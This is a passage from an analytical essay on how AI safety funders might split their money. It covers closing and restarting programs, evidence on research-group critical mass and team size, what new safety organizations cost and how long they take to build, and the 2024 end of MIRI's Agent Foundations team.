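Closing the training program also carries a risk that average costs don't show. The funder would reopen it after seeing evidence of a late arrival, which could well be slower AI progress. In that case, the AI labor available for the restart would be worse than the funder expected when it closed the program.

Suppose a core costs $2 million a year. If AI improves as expected, keeping the core would save $4.5 million at a restart, so the funder should keep it only if the yearly chance of a restart is above about 45%. If progress slows, AI labor does not shorten the delay, so the core would save $10.5 million and the threshold falls to 19%. If most restarts would follow a slowdown, the funder should use a threshold close to 19%, even if it thinks a slowdown is unlikely.

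The funder would still have today's models, probably at lower prices. Transformative AI might also come late because companies or governments choose to slow down. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on safety standards. In that case, very capable AI labor could be available for years before transformative AI arrives, and closing the program would be much less risky.

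### Where the argument fits best and worst

Closing a program and restarting it with AI labor works best for research on measurable faults. The benchmarks, code and records of past experiments can sit unused at almost no cost, and AI agents can start using them quickly. The approach also suits large software projects that nobody needs yet. Jurkovic recommends delaying engineering-heavy work until engineering is cheap relative to other work, and a funder may do better to pause such a project than to pay people to finish it now.

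AI agents could quickly restart only part of an evaluation program. They could rebuild its test software, but they could not quickly regain a developer's trust or its permission to test an unreleased model. The funder would also want the program back just when advanced AI looked more likely to arrive early, and a delay of even a few weeks would matter. The funder could let most of the programmers go but keep the few people who maintain relationships with developers.

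The argument is weaker for theory. Theory programs leave behind written work that AI researchers may be able to use, and they need few expensive experiments, but someone who understands the subject has to judge what the AI researchers produce. Closing a theory program would do less harm if theorists with that knowledge would still be available after a few years in other jobs.

The argument is weakest for a training program, because the program exists to produce people. AI tutors might teach some of the material, but the program would still need mentors, and employers for its graduates. AI progress could still justify closing the program if agents take over the work its graduates would have done, but then the funder may never need to restart it. Jurkovic expects there may first be a period when AI companies want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. The program could prepare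 students for those jobs, but it would have to teach them to judge research as well as do it.

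## Does research need a critical mass?

The case for concentration depends partly on the empirical claim that research groups below some size do poor work or fail. University managers call that size critical mass, a term from nuclear physics. The fixed-cost model used an extreme version of the claim, in which a program produces nothing on $8 million a year or less. Studies of universities support a milder version, in which small groups tend to score worse than medium-sized ones but the gap narrows gradually as they grow. The studies show no size at which good work suddenly becomes possible.

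### Kenna and Berche's model

The most detailed attempt to measure critical mass begins from the idea that colleagues make each other better. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, note that a group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If a is the average strength of the individual members and b the average benefit from each pair, the group's total strength is

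S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2.

Dividing by N gives the quality per person:

s = (a − b/2) + (b/2)N.

Quality therefore rises in a straight line as the group grows. But a researcher can work closely with only so many colleagues. Above a certain size, N_c, the group breaks into subgroups, new members add fewer useful links, and the line becomes flatter:

s = a₁ + b₁N up to N_c
s = a₂ + b₂N above N_c, where b₂ is smaller than b₁.

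Kenna and Berche call N_c the upper critical mass. They also define a lower critical mass, N_k, below which they consider a group vulnerable in the long run. They derive N_k by asking where one extra researcher would add most to a whole discipline, not from records of groups that closed. In the simplest case, quality is flat above N_c, so a newcomer to a group larger than N_c adds a₁ + b₁N_c, the same as everyone else there. A newcomer to a group smaller than N_c adds about a₁ + 2b₁N, by doing their own work and improving their colleagues' work. This is more than a newcomer adds to the larger group once N passes N_c/2, so N_k is half of N_c.

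The data come from the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded university research subject by subject, and funding bodies used the grades to share out money. Kenna and Berche turned the grades into a score out of 100 with England's funding formula,

s = p₄ + (3/7)p₃ + (1/7)p₂,

where p₄ is the percentage of a group's research that the panel rated world-leading, p₃ the percentage it rated internationally excellent, and p₂ the percentage it rated internationally recognized. They then plotted score against group size and fitted two straight lines by regression, which also estimated the point where the lines meet.

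*Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011) fits two lines for applied mathematics groups of N people: roughly 5 + 2.5N for groups of up to 12, and 32 + 0.4N for larger ones. The table shows what these lines imply, including the effect of losing a tenth of the staff.

| Researchers | Score per person | Total strength | Strength lost with a tenth of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 38 | 15% |
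| 6 | 20.0 | 120 | 17% |
| 12 | 35.0 | 420 | 18% |
| 24 | 41.6 | 998 | 12% |

If size causes these differences, a group of 12 that loses a small share of its staff loses almost twice that share of its strength. The logarithmic model behind gradual reweighting omits this extra loss, though the loss is far from a collapse. Splitting a group also reduces total strength more when the group is small. Two groups of six have 43% less total strength than one group of 12, while two groups of 12 have 16% less than one group of 24. Returns increase over this range, but the model has no minimum size below which output disappears.

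### Estimates for different subjects

The estimates vary widely between subjects. Most of the upper values below come from a later review, *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015).

| Subject | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Economics | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 11 ± 3 |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 13 ± 2 |
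| Statistics and operational research | 9 ± 3 | 17 ± 6 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 19 ± 3 |
| Physics | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25 ± 5 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 41 ± 8 |
| Computer science (three candidates) | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11, 33 or 49 |

Computer science is probably the closest of these to most AI safety work, and its critical mass is the least certain. Three breakpoints each fit the data on its 81 groups almost equally well, which Kenna and Berche interpret as a sign that the subject combines several kinds of work with different critical masses. For the smallest of the three, the data can't rule out a single straight line with no breakpoint. Kenna and Berche left engineering out because they found no clear pattern in it.

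The estimate for statistics is also fragile. Kenna and Berche obtained it after dropping the largest entry, a joint submission from two universities that they did not consider a single group. Even then, the change in slope was not statistically significant. A smooth curve explained almost as much of the variation in scores (59.9%) as the two lines did (60.3%). The evidence that quality rises with size in most subjects is much stronger than the evidence for the exact size at which the rise slows.

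### No sign of a cliff

The individual scores in statistics show that small groups can do as well as larger ones, or better. Greenwich entered two people and scored 22.9, the same as Salford with almost ten. Nottingham's nine statisticians outscored Southampton's 29. Among large groups, extra size brings little further benefit in many subjects. Berche and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring physics group was Lancaster's, with 26 staff, while Cambridge had the largest, with 141.

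They reject the popular idea of critical mass as a threshold for good research. Several analyses of citation counts had found no evidence of one, and they describe their own lower critical mass as "not directly perceptible or measurable". A funder should therefore not treat the 5.6 or 24.6 for computer science as the minimum headcount for keeping a group open.

These data are less useful for judging whether small groups fail, because the exercise covered only groups that still existed and that a university chose to enter. A group of three that had broken up in 2006 would not appear. The smallest chemistry group had ten staff, and Kenna and Berche suggest that most smaller ones had already disappeared. They may be right, but one physics entry was a single person. Testing the claim about survival would require following groups of different sizes for years and counting how many closed.

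### Do good groups grow, or do large groups become good?

Kenna and Berche accept that good groups attract more staff and money, but doubt that this is the main reason quality rises with size. If it were, they argue, quality and size would rise together until groups reached the highest possible score. The line flattens well before that, so they conclude that interaction between colleagues matters more.

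That argument rules out only a simple version of the alternative. A department's size also depends on how many students it teaches. If good departments grow because they are good, but a few very large ones are large because they teach a lot, the line would also rise and then flatten. A rich university could also pay for both better researchers and more of them.

The scoring may also favor large groups directly. In mathematics and computing, publications and other outputs made up 70% of the assessment, research environment (including income, facilities and research students) 20%, and signs of esteem such as prizes 10% (Kenna and Berche, 2010, *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines*). A large department can probably show a lively environment more easily, even if its papers are no better. The losses in the applied mathematics table are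 therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Universities and whole countries

Economists usually ask a slightly different question, which is whether a university that doubles its staff and equipment will more than double its output. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reviews eight studies of this kind. Of the two that compared countries, one found increasing returns in more than two-thirds of its countries, and the other, on economics research, found them in every country except the United States.

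The results for universities are mixed. Of the two studies that looked only at research, one found constant returns in British economics departments. The other found that returns at Dutch universities could be increasing, constant or decreasing, depending on what each specialized in. Three others also counted teaching. They found constant or nearly constant returns in Australia and England, and decreasing returns on average in the United States. A sixth study found increasing returns in the five departments with the least efficient size at a Taiwanese university, but gave no overall result.

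AI Impacts suggests that a country might have too few universities even though most of those it has are too large. If AI safety were similar, the field would benefit from more money, but a funder would do better to start new groups than to enlarge the biggest ones. The evidence is limited. AI Impacts calls its results preliminary and its search incomplete, and the studies count papers, citations and patents, which may not measure useful knowledge well. Most of the studies rate each institution against the best performers in the same sample, so at least one always counts as perfectly efficient. The method is also sensitive to measurement errors. The country figures include research outside universities, which could explain part of the difference between the country and university results.

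### Larger grants or more of them

Funders control the size of grants more directly than the size of groups. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 papers on whether to give large sums to a few researchers or smaller sums to many. Nineteen of the papers compared grant size with performance. Seventeen found a negative relationship, no clear relationship, or returns that leveled off or diminished above some size. The other two found better performance with larger grants but didn't test for diminishing returns.

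The size at which returns diminish varies widely. In a study of 2,938 grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, laboratories gained little from funding above about $300,000, and output fell above about $750,000. Among 1,755 grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health, returns began to diminish only above about $4.5 million. Several studies favored teams averaging five to eight people. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, but that the funding needed for critical mass "may not necessarily be very high".

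These findings count against making successful programs ever larger, but they are less relevant to starting new ones. A university laboratory often has its building, administration and some salaries paid for before it wins a grant, while a new AI safety organization may need grants to cover all of these fixed costs. The studies also come mostly from North America and from biomedicine, and nearly all measure performance by publications and citations.

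### Small teams and new ideas

Even if small teams produce less, their work might be more original. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tested this on more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019. They used a disruption index, which depends on how later papers cite a given paper:

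D = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means the paper has replaced the work it drew on, and a score near −1 means people nearly always cite it together with that work.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. About two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared each scientist's work in small teams with their work in large ones. Engineering and computing were consistent exceptions, perhaps because the data covered only journals and these fields publish mainly at conferences. Among papers that acknowledged grants from major government agencies, small teams were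 no more disruptive than large ones, so a funder can't assume that a small grant will lead to original work.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli disputed the main result, finding that larger teams were more disruptive once they allowed for the number of references and citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced this when they counted citations over five years, but found that smaller teams were more disruptive over ten years or more. They think small teams' work takes longer to gain recognition.

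Huang and Xie raised a deeper objection in October 2026 in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. Large teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely later papers are to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's disruption score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until every team size had lists of similar length, larger teams became the more disruptive ones. They also built a measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time, and on it average disruption rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They don't claim that adding authors causes the increase.

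Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defended the original index the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, which shows that the new measure rates almost all important work as disruptive. Of the 107 Nobel Prize papers that the original index classes as developing earlier work, the new one gives 106 a positive, or disruptive, score. This happens because most references have few citations, and a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper citing it can't produce a negative score. Among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were still more likely than solo authors to produce work that strongly developed earlier ideas.

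Researchers still dispute the direction of the effect, but neither side has found a minimum team size. Even on Huang and Xie's measure, solo authors are not far behind. This is some reason for a funder of alignment theory, where a single idea might matter more than a large volume of papers, to keep funding groups of two or three. But the number of authors on a paper is weak evidence about how large an organization needs to be, because three authors may work in a laboratory of fifty.

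### Team size in AI research

Recent studies of AI research report the size of teams more often than their performance. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that papers with several authors are becoming the norm in all five subfields it covers. One multilingual benchmark had 77 authors, which the study attributes to the work of collecting data and building evaluation tools. An evaluation program that develops large tests may therefore need more people than a theory group.

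*Constructing BERT Models* (Cao and Li, 2026) compares team size with citations for 4,208 papers on BERT, an influential early language model, and its successors. Its regression implies that each additional author is associated with about 7% more citations in the first year and about 5% more over three years. Adding a fifth author to a team of four increases its size by 25%, so citations grow much more slowly than headcount. As with Kenna and Berche's data, part of the association may exist because promising projects attract more people.

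AI tools might reduce the number of people that a project needs. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) reports that, in one matched sample of journal articles, those with more signs of AI-assisted writing had an average of 5.81 authors, compared with 6.07 for those with fewer. The difference is small and may not be causal, and AI agents can now do much more than help with writing.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in AI safety and ethics. About 78% of the authors in its dataset appeared on only one paper. Many people in the field evidently contribute briefly or have only just arrived, whereas Kenna and Berche's model assumes colleagues who have had time to learn to work together.

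### How far AI safety groups resemble university departments

A "group" in Kenna and Berche's data is all the staff that one university entered in one subject, most of them permanent. An AI safety organization may be a single project team on short grants. Its members may also have many of their discussions with people who work elsewhere. If a theory group of three shares an office with two similar groups, it could have most of the benefits of a group of nine.

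The comparison works best for alignment theory, which resembles mathematics and philosophy. It is less certain for evaluations, which resemble computer science and engineering. It hardly applies to a training program, whose minimum size depends little on how well the staff work together.

The choice of comparison matters a lot to the $20 million funder. Suppose each researcher costs $300,000 a year, an invented figure. The budget then pays for 66 people. In philosophy, quality stops rising once a group has about 19 people, who would cost $5.7 million. If alignment theory is similar, the funder could pay for three groups of that size and would lose almost nothing by dividing its money between two scenarios.

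The highest estimate for computer science is 49 people. A full-sized group would then cost $14.7 million, and the funder could afford only one. Two groups of 33 would produce up to a third less than a single group of 66. The fixed-cost model gave a loss of about 40% for an even split at equal weights, so the argument for concentration is nearly as strong here, even without a threshold. The true loss is probably smaller, since some of the large departments used in the estimate grew because they were already good.

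## What it costs to start an AI safety program

A group of about five AI safety researchers can work for a year on $1 million to $2 million, far less than the $8 million a year assumed in the fixed-cost model. Large research organizations need tens of millions, as do programs that train models nearly as capable as the most advanced AI systems. Many programs are limited more by time than by money, because a new organization may need most of a year to hire its staff and test its plans.

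### The size of the field

In September 2025, AI safety organizations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The count is based on a list of known organizations, with staff numbers estimated mostly from their websites. It misses many academics and Chinese groups, and probably includes too many people at policy institutes that only partly work on AI safety.

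Most of these organizations are small. Of the 70 technical groups on the list, 39 had five people or fewer. The Alignment Research Center, a well-known theory group, had four. The largest evaluation groups were the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. About half of the 45 non-technical organizations had eight people or fewer. Groups of two to five people can exist at least for a while, but the list doesn't show how much they produce or how many others failed before they could be counted.

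Funders' commitments to AI safety have grown much faster than the field's staff. The figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $570 million in giving for 2025 and an expected $1.9 billion for 2026, though many are best guesses and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it through another. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. Some of the new grants cover several years, so organizations will spend less in 2026 than funders commit. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year.

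### Four kinds of program

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, gives a rough idea of what new organizations cost. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

- Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million let founders develop an idea, build a team and test their approach over 9 to 18 months.
- Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million let a founding team launch and expand an organization over 18 to 36 months.
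- Scale grants of $20 million to $200 million or more go to exceptional founding teams or to organizations with a strong record.

Organizations rarely publish their set-up costs separately, so the pre-seed range is probably the best guide to them. The table combines it with an assumed cost of $300,000 per person per year. These estimates are rough, and the times are the least certain.

| Program | Set-up cost | Yearly running cost | Time to first useful output |
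|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group of 5 | $0.2–0.5 million | $1–2 million | 6–12 months |
| Evaluation or interpretability organization of 20–30 | $1–2 million | $6–9 million, plus heavy computing | 9–18 months |
| Program that adapts existing models, 5–10 people | $0.2–1 million | $2–4 million | 6–12 months |
| Program that trains near-frontier models | $50 million or more | Tens of millions | 1–2 years or more |
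| Policy or talent program of 5–10 people | $0.2–1 million | $1–3 million | 6–12 months |

A small theory program is cheap to start because salaries are the main cost. Some theory work doesn't need an organization. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, divided $132,000 among eight applicants in its first round.

Resolution, a new alignment organization, is betting that theory will go better on a much larger scale. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and the need for computing power. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Even 80 people at $300,000 a year each would cost only $48 million over two years. Much of the rest is presumably for salaries well above those at most nonprofits and for computing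 power, although Resolution plans no large training runs.

Resolution wants to be large mainly because it expects AI agents to do much of the research. That requires engineers, a lot of model time, and security good enough for AI developers to share their best models. A single organization can spread these costs over several lines of research. Resolution's founders also expect partial results in one area to fill gaps in another, but only if researchers talk often. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only about six exchanges. Resolution will have a handful of research directors, each with their own team. With five teams, a staff of 40 to 80 would mean 8 to 16 people per team, and university groups of that size still seem to benefit from extra colleagues.

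Evaluation and interpretability groups, which test models or study their internal workings, usually need more engineers. Epoch AI, which does benchmarking and data work as well as forecasting, had about 25 people in the 2025 count. It is now roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year grant of $68 million, or $22.7 million a year. If it grows to 75 staff, that is about $300,000 per person a year. FAR.AI, a technical research group with about 15 people in the same count, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

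Redwood Research, which works on AI control, had about ten people in the 2025 count. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood ran on a $36 million grant, and Coefficient Giving soon afterwards put its support for Redwood at more than $70 million over two years. These sums are far above the minimum for an organization of this kind and pay for expansion. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries.

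Costs vary most among programs that train models. Many fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. For a project that needs no more than this, computing power costs less than one researcher. Training a new model near the frontier is much more expensive. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, guessed that an organization would need at least about $50 million to do it, and the minimum is probably higher now.

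Policy and talent programs can start small. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a 2025 grant of about $1.04 million to ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people moving into alignment work. In policy, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million in total, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. A small policy team can publish a proposal within months, but any effect it has will depend on when governments are ready to act.

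A talent program's contribution to research also depends on what happens to its graduates. Research fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked at AI safety organizations a year earlier. Many of those graduates need supervision from experienced colleagues, who are scarce. A new training program could therefore run its first course within six months and still add little to the field's research.

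### Which funders can afford them

The next table compares some of these grants with the yearly budgets of the Transformative AI Fund, the $20 million funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. The Transformative AI Fund has the smallest budget and usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. For multi-year grants with a published length, the table uses the average amount per year.

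| Grant | $4 million fund | $20 million funder | $64 million fund | $1 billion funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, $1.04 million | 26% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| BlueDot Impact, $8.5 million a year | 213% | 43% | 13% | 0.9% |
| Epoch AI, $22.7 million a year | 568% | 114% | 35% | 2% |
| Redwood Research, $35 million a year | 875% | 175% | 55% | 4% |
| Resolution, $108 million base | 2,700% | 540% | 169% | 11% |

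A single grant may cover only part of an organization's budget, so these shares may understate the full costs. Still, the $20 million funder's budget is many times the fixed cost of most small programs, so the fixed-cost model gives nearly the same split as the proportional rule. The case for concentrating is much stronger if the funder wants to build another organization like Epoch or Resolution. It is also stronger for a small fund, since even one program like ARENA would take a quarter of its money.

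### The dispute over new organizations

Hobbhahn's guess about training costs was part of a broader argument for founding more AI safety organizations. He thought existing groups couldn't hire fast enough to use the people who wanted to join. He roughly estimated that there were 2 to 20 qualified people for every place. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the higher added people who would need up to half a year and some mentoring.

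Hobbhahn also thought that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed, because most of their staff would otherwise not have worked on AI safety and could take their new skills to another group. He suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. He had just founded an organization and acknowledged that this biased him. He also accepted that joining an existing group normally makes more sense.

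Grantmakers had reasons to be more cautious. At the time, only one person at Open Philanthropy worked mainly on technical safety grants. That officer said that new organizations, especially those with young and inexperienced founders, often brought complications that academic grants didn't. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training. Others in the field worried that rapid growth would lower the quality of its research.

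A founder of MATS, a large research fellowship, argued in 2025 that funders could protect quality by keeping high standards for grants, without holding back the whole field. Applications for fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, but the number of people doing research grew only 1.25-fold. The founder, who has an obvious interest in the argument, blamed a culture that gives researchers more status and pay than people who build organizations. Still, the growth figures do suggest that organizations were expanding too slowly to employ everyone who could contribute.

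Funders have since moved a long way towards the founders' side. Besides opening Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving pays a bounty for referring successful founders and has started a talent scout program. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, which its AI governance team published in December 2025, reports that persuading people to start projects nobody had proposed had gone well but took much more staff time than judging applications. Halcyon Futures, which combines an incubator with a grant program, says it has helped launch 30 organizations and companies, which have since received $500 million in funding.

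The shortage of grantmakers has eased less than the shortage of money. Coefficient Giving now has 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to give away tens of billions of dollars over several years and are waiting for very few advisers. Small first grants are another weak point. EA Funds (2026) points out that large grants to established groups are possible only because someone once made small ones. Its Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, and BlueDot now makes many small grants.

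Hobbhahn's claim that failures do little harm is plausible for junior founders who have no other way into the field, but weaker for senior researchers. Resolution says a shortage of experienced people for founding teams is one obstacle to spending the available money, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. Such a person could spend two years at an organization that fails, when they might have supervised several others. The list of technical groups records only three closures among 70, but it probably omits many short-lived groups, so it is weak evidence of how often new ones fail.

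### Sharing the fixed costs

A new group can avoid some set-up costs by using services that others have already paid for. Coefficient Giving will fund individuals at the pre-seed stage before they have a legal entity, and at the seed stage they can work through a fiscal sponsor. A project inside a university saves even more. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £27 million in total when the institute announced the project's first 60 awardees, so those grants average at most £450,000.

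Incubators shorten the search for money and advice. BlueDot runs a five-day program for founders. If it likes their pitch, it offers them up to $200,000, which it pays within two weeks if they make good progress. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If resources like these cover most of a small program's other expenses, its minimum budget is little more than its salaries.

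Open research tools have a similar effect, because a new group can use test software or training code that another group has published. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with related organizations, but it doesn't yet know how to do so while maintaining the security that its access to private models depends on.

Donors can also share a project's costs through Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, without committing money in advance. It expected to give about $45 million in its first round. It normally adds a 5% fee, which is $25,000 on a $500,000 grant.

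Shared services rarely provide mentors or access to private models. Coefficient Giving advises some founders to start a team inside an existing organization instead of founding a new one, if the host already has the expertise, reputation or access to scarce resources the work requires.

### How quickly money can do good

The gap between money and staff affects which timeline a funder should plan for. In January 2026, Forethought compared scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concluded that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation happens in 2 to 10 years. People who can do useful work immediately have more leverage if it happens early in that range, while funders have more if it happens later.

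Forethought estimates that the future would be 30–50% better if humans avoided a takeover in the 2035 scenario than if they avoided one in the 2027 scenario, partly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to lower it by 1.3–1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could have this much more effect in the 2027 scenario, since fewer other people would have time to help.

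Funders are in a different position because large sums take time to absorb. If AI research is automated by 2027, people who can use money are scarcer than money itself, and tens of billions of dollars would arrive too late to start many projects or train new researchers. By 2035, the same money could build organizations and might pay for large numbers of AI workers. The field's own resources could also grow. Forethought cites past growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community, which has provided much of the field's money and staff. At that rate, the community's resources would multiply by two to six over eight years. Other institutions would also spend more by then, so each additional donor would do less good.

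Forethought expects work on other problems, such as AI-enabled coups, to have the most leverage if timelines are longer than ten years. It calls the whole analysis a rough research note, and its estimates of the value of the future depend heavily on political judgments, including how much influence authoritarian governments would have by 2045.

Events since January support the distinction between committing money and using it. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, but allowed two years to reach its planned size. BlueDot received a $25.6 million grant in 2025 and still had six staff in spring 2026. It then grew to 20 in six months and plans to have about 50 within another year. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, wants money to reach advocacy groups within weeks, but warns that turning it into impact also takes time.

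Waiting for the 2035 scenario carries a financial risk, because much of the expected money depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, considers a fall in that value of around 80% within two years. Such a crash would probably also make the 2035 scenario look more likely, so the funder might want to expand its training program just as other donors had less to give. This is some reason to pay for long-lived programs while money is plentiful.

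### When the build time is too long

A new program has no value if transformative AI arrives before the program is ready. Let b be the build time, in months, from the funding decision to the program's first useful output, and let T be the number of months until transformative AI arrives. The program has T − b useful months if T is larger than b, and none otherwise. With a build time of 18 months, it would have six useful months if transformative AI arrived in two years and none if it arrived in one.

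The arrival date is uncertain, so the funder has to average over the possibilities. Suppose that in the early scenario every month of the next 24 is equally likely, and in the late one every month between 10 and 20 years from now. If each working month is equally useful, the program loses the following shares of the value it would have if it were ready today:

| Build time | Value lost in the early scenario | Value lost in the late scenario |
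|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 44% | 3% |
| 12 months | 75% | 7% |
| 18 months | 94% | 10% |
| 24 months | 100% | 13% |

The losses in the early scenario are smaller if the final months matter most. If all of a program's value came from being ready at the end, a program that took 12 months to build would lose 50% of its value instead of 75%. A program that is never finished may also leave behind trained staff or software that others can use.

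Build time can reverse the funder's choice of program. If the funder had to create both programs from scratch, and each took a year, the spring weights would fall to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for evaluation and 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.37 for training. The training program would then be the better one to found, even though the early scenario mattered more. Money for the early scenario should go mainly to existing evaluation groups that can use it within weeks.

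Part of the build time is the wait for a grant. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first speaking to its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took more than five months from its April deadline to publish its 2026 recommendations. In the early scenario, a wait that long would by itself reduce a new program's value by almost 40%.

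A funder can also save time by moving an existing team. Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research nonprofit, and had already worked together. They could start sooner than a group of strangers, but any work they had to abandon in their old jobs is a loss to count against the new organization.

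## What is lost when a program closes

When a program closes, its papers last for decades, but its team breaks up quickly and some of its skill was never written down. The best-documented closure in AI safety suggests that a small theory program can return after about two years if its researchers stay in the field. Studies of aircraft production and weapons design are less encouraging about skills learned through practice.

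### The end of MIRI's Agent Foundations team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that spent most of its first 24 years on the technical side of AI risk. One question its Agent Foundations team studied was when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is hard because the system has to trust a successor that may be smarter than itself and whose behavior it can't predict in detail. Research like this is more useful if transformative AI arrives late.

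MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and started moving towards communications and governance in 2023. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had also made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. One of MIRI's main objectives therefore became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Research remained an objective, though probably a lower priority than policy and communications. In the April newsletter, Harlan Stewart wrote that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programs.

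Two months later, on June 14, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the senior figures who had set up and sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time and had moved on to other priorities.

MIRI's leadership had considered keeping the team, either by changing the focus of its research or by making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts. MIRI decided that parting ways "made the most sense" but did not explain why it rejected the alternatives.

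MIRI could have afforded to continue the program for some time, but it wanted to do something else with the money. At the end of 2024, it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025 because it was hiring for its new teams. At the $300,000 per researcher assumed earlier, five theorists would have cost $1.5 million a year.

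Few of the theorists' skills were useful for persuading governments, so after the pivot MIRI had to recruit communications staff and build a technical governance team, which had two people in April 2024 and was meant to grow to between five and eight. When a reader complained that MIRI's end-of-year update contained barely any details of its work, a member of the communications team replied that much of the year's energy had gone into hiring, setting up the new teams and longer projects that weren't ready to announce. MIRI also didn't know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would fund policy work. A funder that pivots should consider these difficulties as well as the loss of the old program.

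### What happened to the researchers

The disruption began before the team left. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote on August 8 that the decision process, and later the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. By then he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no new funding. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters make regular payments, but one reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then available to earn a salary. He planned to continue the same research because several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him not to switch.

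The team also had no new host institution. In the comments on the June newsletter, one person who had spent a few weeks helping its members look for a fiscal sponsor thought this would probably work for most of them. But the group had not yet agreed on a leader or an agenda. Another commenter thought they should start with an umbrella organization for individual researchers and let a shared agenda emerge from their work.

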